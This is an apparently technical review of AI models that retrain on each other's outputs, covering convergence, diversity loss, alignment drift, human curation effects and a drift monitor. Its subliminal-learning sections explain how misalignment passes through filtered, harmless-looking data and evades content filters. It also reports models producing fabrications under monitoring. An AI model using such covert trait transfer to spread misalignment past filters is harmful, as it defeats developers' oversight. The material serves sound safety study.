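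The test has a more serious weakness when a model has several parameters. The amplification factor divides the largest sensitivity by the smallest curvature, even if the two belong to different parameters. Suppose a learner estimates the means of two lengths, each of which varies with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter. Its factor is s. Recording the second length in millimeters raises its standard deviation to 10 and lowers the curvature in that direction to 1/100, so the factor rises to 100s. The test now passes only for s below 0.01, although the learners behave as before and converge for every s below 1.

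Large neural networks usually have much more uneven curvature than this, so the test may fail for them at almost any useful synthetic share. Rescaling the parameters first would help. Wei and colleagues in effect do this in a separate calculation for one model that trains on its own outputs, and find local convergence if

s/(1 − s) < 1/(2q)

where q = Ld/μ, as in Bertrand and colleagues' condition. For q = 0.5, this permits any s below 1/2, compared with 1/4 under the older condition. For a perfect model, with q = 0, it permits every s below 1.

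### Diversity as smoothing

If the models have different real data, we may also want to know how much of that difference survives. Wei and colleagues convert each output into a list of numbers, called features, and average the features over all of a model's outputs. They define the system's diversity as the variance of these averages across models, which ignores differences that leave the averages unchanged. If the only feature is brightness, a model that draws gray squares counts as identical to one that draws equal numbers of black and white squares.

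At a fixed point, a model that reproduces its training mixture exactly has an average output of

(1 − s) × its real-data mean + s × the weighted average of its sources' outputs

Let W be the matrix of weights, and suppose that all models have the same s. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

outputs = (1 − s)·(I + sW + s²W² + …) × real-data means

Each model's average output is therefore a weighted average of real-data means from across the network. The influence of real data is multiplied by s with each arrow it travels along. The matrix of these weights, which Wei and colleagues call a smoothing operator, equals (I + λL)⁻¹, where λ = s/(1 − s) and L = I − W.

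For a symmetric graph, where i takes the same fraction from j as j takes from i, we can calculate how much it smooths. The eigenvectors of L then split the real-data means into independent patterns across the models. Smoothing divides a pattern with eigenvalue k by 1 + λk. The pattern in which all models are equal has eigenvalue 0, so it passes through unchanged, but it contributes nothing to diversity. Let m be the second-smallest eigenvalue, known as the graph's algebraic connectivity. Every pattern of disagreement shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + λm, and since diversity is a squared quantity,

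diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data / (1 + λm)²

For the two mean-estimating learners, L has eigenvalues 0 and 2. At s = 0.5, λ is 1 and the formula gives 1/9. This agrees with the earlier result, where the real means were 1 apart and the estimates settled 1/3 apart, a squared ratio of 1/9.

| Symmetric graph | Connectivity m | Most diversity that can survive, s = 0.5 | Same, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
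| Two models training on each other | 2 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Ten models, each drawing equally on all ten | 1 | 25% | 1% |
| Ring of ten, half from each neighbor | 0.19 | 70% | 14% |
| Two groups of five, 1% from the other group | 0.02 | 96% | 72% |

These are upper limits. At s = 0.5 in the last row, a difference between the two groups survives almost entirely, but the variance within a group falls to 25 percent of its original value.

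The same equation appears in sociology in the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, where people repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions with their own initial opinion, which corresponds to the real data. *Towards Consensus* (2022) notes that on undirected networks the final opinions are a contraction of the initial ones, and *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) shows that their variance can't exceed the initial variance.

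### Why the general bound cannot show shrinkage

Wei and colleagues also state a bound for graphs that aren't symmetric. If the models reproduce their training mixtures exactly, it is

diversity of outputs ≤ 2N² × diversity of real data

where N is the spectral norm of the smoothing matrix. They call N² a "collapse coefficient". But smoothing leaves the all-equal pattern unchanged, so N is at least 1 on every graph, and the bound is never below twice the diversity of the real data. It cannot show that diversity shrinks at all.

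A better proof could remove the factor of 2 and the all-equal pattern, but the conclusion would still be false for some directed graphs. Suppose model A's real data have mean 1, and nine other models have real data with mean 0. A and five of the others train on their own outputs, while the remaining four take their synthetic data from A. At s = 0.9, those four settle at 0.9, and the rest stay at their real means. Diversity, measured by the variance across the ten models, rises from 0.09 to 0.21 without any instability, because coupling has turned one unusual model into a group of five.

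Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, derive conditions on people's ties and susceptibilities under which opinions can become more spread out. They point out that much earlier work used a restricted model in which this can't happen.

Symmetry is a strong assumption for AI developers. In a symmetric graph, each model's outgoing weights also add up to 1, so no model can be a bigger source than any other. That excludes a model whose outputs many developers use, such as Qwen in the earlier examples.

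Diversity can also come from error. If a model can't reproduce its training mixture, the mismatch appears in the formula alongside the real-data means, with a weight that grows with λ. More synthetic data can then make the models more similar while also amplifying the errors that make them differ.

### Four image generators on four graphs

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on two diffusion models and two flow-matching models, which learn a smooth path from random noise to images. All four were pretrained, and the experiment continued their training on CIFAR-10. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then trained on 10,000, some real and some synthetic. The diffusion models took 100 training steps per round and the flow-matching models took 600, so each round was closer to a partial update than to full retraining. The four graphs were isolated models, a weak ring, a strong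 ring and a graph with shorter cycles.

To study stability, Wei and colleagues gave all the models real images from all ten classes and measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. On every graph, quality got worse as s increased, though some models were more sensitive than others. The isolated models and the weak ring followed different trends despite having the same spectral norm. They consider this consistent with their spectral-radius test.

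The evidence from the image models supports the theorem only weakly, because it does not include estimates of their amplification factors, so nobody knows which runs should have passed. The theorem also doesn't predict the decline in quality. Perfect models with the same real data and unlimited samples would start at a fixed point and stay there for every s. The decline must involve factors the theory leaves out, such as sampling noise and imperfect training.

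Cycles had inconsistent effects. On CIFAR-10, the graph with shorter cycles lost less quality than the strong ring. In a second set of experiments, with small models and two-dimensional data from eight Gaussians, short cycles sometimes increased the deterioration. Wei and colleagues explain the inconsistency by which models are in the cycle. One of the small models, a GAN, was less stable than the others. When it was in strong cycles, all four models deteriorated more than they did on a similar graph where it was largely outside them. In these experiments, the strong ring also deteriorated faster than the weak one, whereas in the exactly solvable system the strong ring was slightly more stable.

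In the diversity experiments, one model kept all ten classes, while the others received only cats and deer, only dogs and frogs, or only horses, ships and trucks. On the connected graphs, diversity generally fell further as s increased, and it fell faster in the strong ring than in the weak one, as the smoothing formula predicts. Diversity among the isolated models did not fall as s increased. The theory predicts this too, but Wei and colleagues attribute the diversity they measured there to instability, with each model deteriorating differently.

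Diversity fell more slowly in the fourth graph than in either ring, which the discussion of the CIFAR-10 results attributes to the graph being less dense. But the appendix with exact calculations describes the same graph as fully connected. In that case the smoothing formula leaves 25 percent of the diversity at s = 0.5, compared with 25 to 40 percent for the weak ring, so diversity should have fallen at least as far as in the weak ring. Whether the result supports or contradicts the theory therefore depends on which description is right. Wei and colleagues averaged the Gaussian experiments over three runs but report no repeats for CIFAR-10, so small differences between graphs may be due to chance.

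### Whether more models help

Smoothing is useful when all the models are learning the same thing. Vu and colleagues calculated the long-run error of four linear learners with the same ground truth, and found that training on a small to moderate share of synthetic data can improve all of them. The gains were larger when private data had more weight, since each learner then had more to learn from the others.

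In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West varied the number of models instead of the graph. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round, they pooled the generated text, shuffled it and divided it equally among the copies. A single model had the lowest prediction error on real text in the first few rounds, but four models had the lowest average error over ten rounds. When they extended the experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models rose further.

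One- and two-model systems collapsed more severely with a larger base model, which increased the advantage of having more models. Replacing 10 percent of the generated text with real text also reduced the damage, but less than adding models did. Some of the advantage of having more models may come from slower training. Each of 16 copies makes five passes through a sixteenth of the data, so it takes about a sixteenth as many training steps per round as a single model and changes less from its starting point.

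## When convergence preserves aligned behaviour

A proof that coupled learners converge does not establish how they behave afterwards. To determine whether retraining preserves alignment, we need a score J(x) that measures how well learners with combined parameters x behave, and a threshold at or above which x is acceptable.

The two mean-estimating learners show that retraining can converge even when it makes one learner less safe. Suppose that each mean is a rate of unsafe behavior, that learner A's real data contain no unsafe behavior, and that learner B's contain only unsafe behavior. A then converges to an unsafe rate of s/(1 + s), which is 0.09 at s = 0.1 and 0.33 at s = 0.5. The retraining map is a contraction at both values of s, so the convergence proof applies equally to both.

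### Four properties

The claim that convergence preserves alignment could mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of theorem.

| Property | Result that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The fixed point is acceptable | A calculation of where the fixed point lies, or a bound on it |
| The whole path is acceptable | A region that no path leaves, such as a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function, in which every point is acceptable |
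| Noise does not push the system out | A bound on the lock-in probability if steps shrink, or a long escape time if they are constant |
| A small change in coupling moves the fixed point only a little | A bound on the shift, derived below |

A learner can start and settle at acceptable unsafe rates but exceed them in between. Suppose A's developer tolerates an unsafe rate of up to 0.4. At s = 0.5, A starts at 0 and settles at 0.33, but full retraining takes it to 0.5 in the first round. The contraction property doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the two learners' combined distance from the fixed point, and B's large initial error passes to A. If both learners instead move halfway to G each round, A's rate goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.31 and approaches 0.33 from below.

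Noise can also make the behaviour unacceptable without moving the system out of its basin. If each round of full retraining adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, A's long-run rate has a standard deviation of about 0.058. The rate exceeds 0.4 in about 12 percent of rounds, although the system has only one basin. A theorem about noise therefore has to bound the chance of leaving the acceptable region, which may be much smaller than the basin.

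### How far coupling moves a fixed point

Let x₀ be a fixed point of the system without coupling. Let G be the retraining map with coupling, and suppose that G is a contraction with factor c and fixed point x*. Since G(x*) = x*,

|x* − x₀| ≤ |G(x*) − G(x₀)| + |G(x₀) − x₀| ≤ c|x* − x₀| + |G(x₀) − x₀|

and therefore

|x* − x₀| ≤ |G(x₀) − x₀| / (1 − c)

The numerator is how far one round of coupled retraining moves the uncoupled system, which a developer could measure. Dividing by 1 − c accounts for all later rounds. If J changes by at most K per unit of distance, coupling lowers J by at most K times this bound. The same argument works for any two levels of coupling.

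If we measure distance for the two learners as the larger of their two errors, then c = s, one round moves each learner by s, and the bound is s/(1 − s). At s = 0.1 the bound is 0.11, close to the true shift of 0.09. At s = 0.5 it is 1, which is uninformative because a rate can never exceed 1. The bound is calculated as if every later round moved the system further in the same direction, but in this example the moves alternate.

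If G contracts only near x₀, we can use a ball of radius r around it. Suppose that G is a contraction with factor c on the ball and that one round moves x₀ by at most (1 − c)r. Then for any x in the ball,

|G(x) − x₀| ≤ cr + (1 − c)r = r

so no path leaves the ball, and all paths that start there converge to one fixed point inside it. If every point in the ball is acceptable, both the path and the fixed point are acceptable. At s = 0.1 the condition holds for r = 0.11, so A's unsafe rate never rises above 0.11.

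A useful value of K would be hard to find for a language model, because a small change in training can alter behavior widely. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, and the models then gave harmful answers on other topics and in other tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

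### Forgetting and lock-in

When retraining is a contraction, models converge to the same behaviour whether or not they start aligned. Suppose a developer makes a model perfectly safe once, then retrains it every round on 90 percent its own outputs and 10 percent web text with an unsafe rate of 0.2. The model's unsafe rate rises to 0.13 after 10 rounds and 0.19 after 30. If safe demonstrations replace half of the web text in every round, the rate settles at 0.1 instead, however the model started. Developers of such a system therefore have to train for alignment in every round.

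A system with several basins can keep its initial alignment without any new supply. Under the earlier drift x − x³, with positive x meaning aligned, a learner that starts at positive x settles at 1 and stays there if there is no noise and no push from other learners. As in the earlier two-speed example, a constant push more negative than −0.385 removes the positive fixed point, and the learner moves to the negative one. The shift bound fails here because 1 − c goes to zero as the push approaches −0.385. Removing the push afterwards doesn't restore alignment, since the learner then settles at −1.

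*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety must decay in any group of models that train on each other's outputs with no outside input. Its proof uses the data processing inequality, which implies that the parameters' information about the human safety standard can't increase from one round to the next. But the information can stay constant, as it can in a system with several basins, so the inequality alone doesn't establish decay.

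Wang and colleagues add two conditions to derive decay. Some safe behaviours must become so rare that a round's training sample often misses them, and training must make a behaviour less likely when the sample contains neither it nor closely related behaviours. The first condition is plausible, since a sample of 10,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of missing a behaviour that appears in one output in 10,000. In their experiment, agents built on the language model Qwen3-8B retrained each other by reinforcement learning for 20 rounds. The harmfulness of their answers to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and they became less accurate on a test of truthfulness. The experiment didn't include a comparison with agents that received outside data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of excluding such data.

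The same paper proposes restoring an earlier checkpoint whenever the models have drifted too far from the original. This can work in a system with several basins because it returns the models to the aligned basin. In a contracting system, the restored models converge to the same fixed point again, so the developer has to change the data.

It is unclear which description fits real language models better. Askin and colleagues misaligned models, then trained them on ordinary prompts with an aligned teacher, which brought misalignment back close to its original level. A misaligned teacher moved aligned students only part of the way towards its own behavior. They suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference, which would fit a deep aligned basin. But the comparison is uneven, because they filtered harmful answers out of the misaligned teacher's data and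 did not filter the aligned teacher's data. Each result also comes from a single round of training, and repeated rounds might give different results.

### Subliminal learning

In the two-learner example, A becomes unsafe because it trains on unsafe outputs. Deleting those outputs before training may not prevent this. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model's traits can pass to another model through data that look unrelated to those traits.

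Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student on the rest without showing it the instruction, then ask for its favorite animal. The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could also pass from teacher to student through filtered numbers, code and written reasoning.

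Their theorem covers a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. Let Δ be a small change that fine-tuning makes to the teacher. The teacher's outputs on the training inputs then change by about MΔ, where the matrix M contains the slope of each output in each parameter. The student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

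student's change = η·MᵀMΔ

The dot product of this change with Δ is η|MΔ|², which is never negative. So the student's step has a component in the teacher's direction unless MΔ is zero. If Δ was a gradient step towards loving cats, the student's step also makes the student love cats more, to first order. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a matrix of the same form for networks with separate output layers for the trait and the training signal.

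The theorem needs a shared starting point because, without one, a student that learns to match its teacher on one output can move away from it on another. Suppose one internal parameter h affects two outputs. The model's preference for cats is 2h, and its tendency to write a certain number is 3h. Raising h from 0 to 0.1 in the teacher increases its preference for cats by 0.2 and its tendency to write the number by 0.3. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns only to match the number must also raise h to 0.1, so its preference for cats rises by 0.2. If the student had started from other parameters, its tendency to write the number might be −3h. Matching the teacher would then require h = −0.1, which would lower the student's preference for cats.

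The theorem covers one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can reduce the fraction of that change the student recovers over many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a whole training run with a small network. They trained ten of a teacher's outputs to recognize handwritten digits. A student with the same starting parameters learned to match only the teacher's three other outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognized 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

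The student's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But 78 percent of them pointed slightly toward it, and this small advantage accumulated, as a small average drift does in the ODE method. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the three outputs as well as before. Removing that component requires knowing the trait in advance. A milder method, which held the student close to its starting behavior early in training, still left accuracy at 49 percent.

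### How robust the effect is

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between models with different starting parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as a nearly random network. Under that assumption, only a student with almost the same internal structure can link a shift in the numbers to the right trait. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer between small language models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or architecture.

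In number tests with the Pythia models, 97 percent of students that learned from a copy of the same model ended up with a stronger preference than any control student. The median rise among these students was 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 percentage points. A shared start therefore matters a great deal in this setting but isn't necessary for transfer. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

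The difference largely disappeared when the student wrote the text itself and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, a method called on-policy distillation. In wider tests of this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers therefore can't rely on different base models to keep their systems uncoupled.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50 percent of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as training, but in 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent before training. Tang and colleagues found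 transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all the weights, so LoRA isn't essential. The strength of the coupling varies so much between settings that a negative result in one is weak evidence about another.

### Why content filters may not reduce the coupling

In the theorem, the student responds to a change Δ in the teacher through the matrix MᵀM, which is part of the Jacobian of the retraining map. The meaning of the training examples doesn't appear in this matrix. A filter changes M by removing some examples, but it breaks the coupling only if MΔ is zero for all the remaining examples. In the small example above, deleting every mention of cats doesn't weaken the number output, so the coupling through h stays as strong as before.

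Tang and colleagues tested how little of the data is needed to transfer a trait. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's answers with random draws at those frequencies. These randomized lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. No single line in such a dataset is suspicious, because the signal is in the frequencies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from the teacher's internal activity while it generated the data eliminated nearly all the transfer.

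Askin and colleagues measured how misalignment passes through harmless-looking data. They fine-tuned teachers on harmful answers, then used them to train aligned students on prompts unrelated to that fine-tuning. For the first and third methods in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered harmful answers out of the teachers' text on general topics. The table shows average misalignment rates for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 6.7 percent, while the teachers averaged 83.3 percent.

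| Training method | Prompts on many topics | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student imitates the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student writes, teacher scores each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student matches the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Changing the subject to mathematics reduced the transfer by more than half, so content affects the strength of the coupling. But it didn't bring misalignment back to 6.7 percent, even though mathematics offers few chances to give harmful advice. In a separate test, filtering out the worst 15 to 20 percent of a student's own answers didn't reduce the transfer at all.

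The synthetic share can also fail to reflect this coupling. Students that learned the teachers' probabilities for the reference answers to the mathematics problems still had a misalignment rate of 21.8 percent. The teachers had not written those answers, so a count of teacher-written text would be zero. A more direct way to measure the coupling is to train two students on the same prompts, one with the original teacher and one with the altered teacher, and compare their scores on J.

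### A proved guarantee and a monitored threshold

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a model that improves by scoring its own answers. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers and treats the one it gives the higher probability as better. This makes likely answers more likely, because the training loss is smallest when each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β limits how far the model moves.

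The theorem concerns the share of prompts for which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. With n samples per round and T rounds, this share is at most of order

1/(gδ√n) · [1/√p + √C / (1 + √(np))^((T−1)/2)]

Here C is the starting model's condition number, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the top answer. It is large when the model is unsure. p is the lowest probability the model ever gives to a top answer, and g is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, each extra round divides the term containing C by about 3.3, so the effect of initial uncertainty fades quickly.

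The proof assumes that the best model is among those the training can reach, that β is at most of order 1/√n, and that p and g are positive in every round. The last assumption is strong because it restricts the whole path of training. It assumes that some failures do not occur, whereas a stability theorem would ideally prove that they cannot.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the model becomes confident, not that it becomes aligned. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer a probability of 60 percent and a safe one 40 percent. With β = 1 and exact updates, the unsafe answer's probability rises to 69, 84 and then 96 percent. Exact updates never change which answer is most likely, so the fixed point is acceptable only if the starting model's most likely answers were already acceptable. Fu and colleagues describe the process as overcoming a poor start, but it overcomes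 only the model's initial uncertainty.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) monitors a system without proving that it converges. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four differences between a model's current answers and its original ones: meaning (0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44, a limit set from 18 calibration tasks, or if other checks fail. Comparing with the original model, and not just the previous version, catches drift that builds up slowly. But if the original was misaligned, staying close to it keeps the misalignment, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

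They tested the system on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Scores rose by 18 percent in programming, 17 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in truthfulness. The average drift index stayed below 0.44 in all three areas, yet the truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations of explicit rules, including 91 fabrications. A low drift index is therefore a poor substitute for measuring J. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5 and 91.5 percent, but its count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure. Each cycle changed the model's prompt, not its weights, so the calibrated limit may not apply to retraining.

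Monitoring doesn't require the assumptions of a convergence proof, but it detects a violation only after a round has produced it. To keep the whole path acceptable, the developer needs a margin below the limit at least as large as the biggest change one round can cause. If the limit on the unsafe rate is 0.4 and a round can add 0.05, retraining has to stop at 0.35. With full retraining at s = 0.5, learner A goes from 0 to 0.5 in one round, so no stopping threshold would prevent the violation. The developer could only test the new version and discard it before release.

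## Human curation when models train on each other's curated outputs

People rarely publish everything that a model generates. The image generator Midjourney, for example, makes four pictures for each prompt, and the user chooses one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users chose this way. Every round of curation favors outputs that people like, so curation might raise the score J from the last section without deliberate alignment training. With one model, curation raises whatever the users reward, but when two models train on each other's curated outputs, more curation can leave a model less aligned.

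### One model and its users

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives each output x a reward r(x). A user sees K outputs and picks one, each with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}. The developer then retrains the model on the picks.

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's outputs have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. With K = 2, a user who sees one of each picks the better one 73 percent of the time. If good outputs have a share p, exact retraining changes it to

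p² + 2p(1 − p)·0.73

With very large K, each round multiplies the odds of a good output by e.

| Round | Good outputs, K = 2 | Good outputs, very large K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 47% | 94% |
| 10 | 92% | 99.96% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r. The average therefore keeps rising until all outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original relative proportions.

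For very large K, t rounds of this process give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises a model's reward while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The penalty has strength 1/t, so it weakens with each round of curation.

Real data limit the effect. If half the training data in the example come from the original distribution, good outputs settle at 16 percent for K = 2 instead of approaching 100. In general, the average of e^r stays above its starting value by at least an amount proportional to s(1 − s)². If s is below 1/K, the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original also stays within ln[(1 − s)/(1 − Ks)]. With four pictures per prompt, this second bound holds only if s is below 1/4.

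To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10. In each of ten rounds, it generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. This reward favors no class explicitly, but the class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. With s = 1/3, the proportions stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

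Curation also optimizes models for the choices of malicious users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from users who made deliberately misleading choices.

### Two models with different users

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models, A and B, each of which may train on real data and on raw and curated outputs of either model. A's users may want different things from B's users. Let s be the synthetic share of A's training data, and let h be the curated share, which is included in s.

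Their convergence condition uses the ratio εL/μ from performative prediction, calculated for each model. If the two ratios are c_A and c_B, the condition is equivalent to

3c_A + c_B < 1 and c_A + 3c_B < 1

If the two ratios are equal, both must be below 1/4. For the two mean-estimating learners, each ratio is s, so the theorem covers them only when s is below 0.25, while the limit is 0.71 under the condition of Narang and colleagues.

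The new condition is stricter because it covers models that retrain together or in either order, even if the order changes between rounds. But all the orders have the same fixed point. The paper's calculations show that, after a round in any order, the distance to that point is at most c_A + c_B + c_A·c_B times its previous value. A sum below 1 is therefore enough for convergence, which allows equal ratios of up to 0.41.

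More real data lowers both ratios, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the system converges if both models use enough of it. They also prove that a model's alignment at the fixed point is then within a constant times s of what it would be if the model trained on real data alone. This bound limits the total damage that synthetic data can do, though the constant may be large. It doesn't determine whether a little more curation helps or hurts.

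### The effect of a little more curation

At the fixed point, the average slope of A's training loss is zero. Extra curated examples push A's parameters in a direction d, the one in which A would move if it trained on curated data alone. B then trains on A's changed outputs and moves too, which changes A's data again. Zhang and colleagues find the total effect by differentiating both models' zero-slope conditions with respect to h:

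change in A's alignment per unit of h = g_A·(S_A d)/(1 − h)

Here g_A is the gradient of A's alignment, the direction in which alignment rises fastest. The matrix S_A maps a push on A to the total change in A once both models have settled. The factor 1/(1 − h) appears because extra curated examples also dilute the rest of the data.

They call this effect self-influence. The effect on B's alignment, called cross-influence, is

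g_B·(S_B C d)/(1 − h)

where C converts a push on A into a push on B, and S_B does for B what S_A does for A.

In the simplest linear case, let W₂ be B's response to A's parameters and W₁ be A's response to B's. If full retraining converges, then

S_A = I + W₁W₂ + (W₁W₂)² + …

The first term is the direct effect of the curated data on A, the next is the effect that returns to A through B, and so on. Alignment can fall even when the curated data push A at least partly in the right direction, so that g_A·d is positive, because the indirect effects can outweigh the direct one.

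### An example in which more curation lowers alignment

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a text model A and an image model B, each with two parameters. A's alignment is its first parameter. Curation pushes that parameter up and the second one down by the same amount, so d = (1, −1), and the cosine of the angle between d and g_A is 0.71. Retraining gives

new a = b + h·d

new b = W₂a, where W₂ = (1/7)·[[−9, 6], [6, 3]]

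At the fixed point, a = h·(I − W₂)⁻¹d, and the inverse is

S_A = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 4]]

In the long run, a unit push on the first parameter raises alignment by 1, and a unit push on the second raises it by 1.5. Each unit of h pushes the first parameter, the rewarded one, up by one unit as intended, but it also pushes the second down by one unit. Curation therefore changes alignment by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per unit of h.

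However, full retraining never reaches this fixed point. W₂ has eigenvalues of about 0.78 and −1.64. If A and B take turns, an error along the second eigenvector changes sign and grows by 64 percent each time A retrains. If they retrain together, the spectral radius is √1.64, or about 1.28, so errors can still grow. Small partial updates do converge, because all the eigenvalues of the joint map have real parts below 1. With simultaneous updates, a constant step size must be below about 0.76 to converge.

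The reversal does not depend on this instability. Keep everything else the same, but let

W₂ = [[−0.5625, 0.46875], [0.46875, 0.609375]]

The spectral radius of W₂ is now about 0.77, so full retraining converges in either order. It also converges when the models retrain together, with a spectral radius of 0.88. The sensitivity matrix becomes

S_A = [[1, 1.2], [1.2, 4]]

and alignment changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 per unit of h. The table shows A's alignment after h rises from 0 to 0.1, with A and B taking turns.

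| Times A has retrained | Alignment, original W₂ | Alignment, stable W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | −0.114 | −0.003 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.048 |
| 4 | −0.345 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 0.522 | 0.019 |
| Fixed point | −0.050 (not reached) | −0.020 |

A developer who tested A after its first retraining would see the full intended gain of 0.1 and might conclude that curation worked. In the stable system, B's first parameter also ends 0.12 lower. If B's users reward the same thing as A's, they lose six times as much as A's users, although nobody changed the curation of B's data.

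### What a reversal requires

Zhang and colleagues prove that more curation always helps A if d points close enough to g_A. In their example, the cosine between d and g_A must be above about 0.997, an angle of less than 5 degrees. Under their convergence condition, a push exactly along g_A always raises alignment. A reversal can therefore happen only if the curated data has side effects, such as when a preference for confident answers also makes them longer.

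It also requires B to transform what it receives. If each model only mixes in the other's outputs, as the mean-estimating learners do, W₁ and W₂ are both s times the identity matrix. S_A then multiplies every push by 1/(1 − s²), which strengthens the effect of curation without changing its direction.

Neither version of the example satisfies the paper's convergence condition, because A's response to B has strength 1. The derivative formula still holds in the example, since it requires only a fixed point where the matrices are invertible. In linear systems of this kind, the condition implies that the product of the two response strengths is below 1/16, so S_A differs from the identity by less than 1/15. A reversal is then possible only if the cosine between d and g_A is below 1/15, so the condition rules out nearly all reversals.

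A reversal doesn't require two models. If a single model's outputs passed through W₂ before returning as training data, the model would have the same fixed point as A. Uneven curvature in the loss can have a similar effect. Suppose alignment is the sum of two parameters, and curated data push the first down by 1 and the second up by 2. With equal curvature, alignment would rise, but if the loss curves ten times as sharply in the second parameter, the parameters move by −1 and +0.2, and alignment falls. Zhang and colleagues say that curation always helps isolated models, unlike coupled ones, but their proof for isolated models covers only pushes that point almost exactly along g_A.

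### Experiments with two models

The first experiment extends the linear example to models with 24 parameters each, arranged in 12 pairs. B rotates each pair by a different angle, between −80 and 85 degrees, and shrinks it, so the system is stable at every coupling strength tested. At h = 0.4, the curated data pushed both models in a direction that looked beneficial at every coupling strength tested. More curation of A's data raised both models' alignment at a coupling strength of 0.2, but at 0.9 it raised A's and lowered B's. The formulas matched the exact derivatives, so cross-influence can also reverse in a stable system.

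The second experiment used two diffusion models, A and B, trained on CIFAR-10. A's simulated users liked warm colors and B's liked cool ones. In each round, each model trained on 8,000 images, half of them real and half curated. Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 curated images to A's data, raising h from 0.5 to 0.6, and compared the results with and without these extra images after 54 rounds.

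The effect of more curation depended on how much of A's synthetic data came from B. In the four settings where at most 30 percent came from B, more curation raised A's reward. In a fifth setting, where the share was higher and B relied less on A, more curation lowered A's reward and raised B's. When A took 70 percent of its synthetic data from B, and B took 80 percent from A, both rewards stayed low and extra curation had little effect. The images in that setting ended up with colors close to those of real photographs.

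These results show that more curation can backfire in trained networks, but the cause may be simpler than in the linear example. Zhang and colleagues suggest that A's curated data pointed in the wrong direction because B's images reflected the opposite taste. In the linear example, the curated data pointed partly in the right direction, but the coupling reversed their effect. The extra images also cut A's share of real data from 0.5 to 0.4, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of curation from the effect of that drop.

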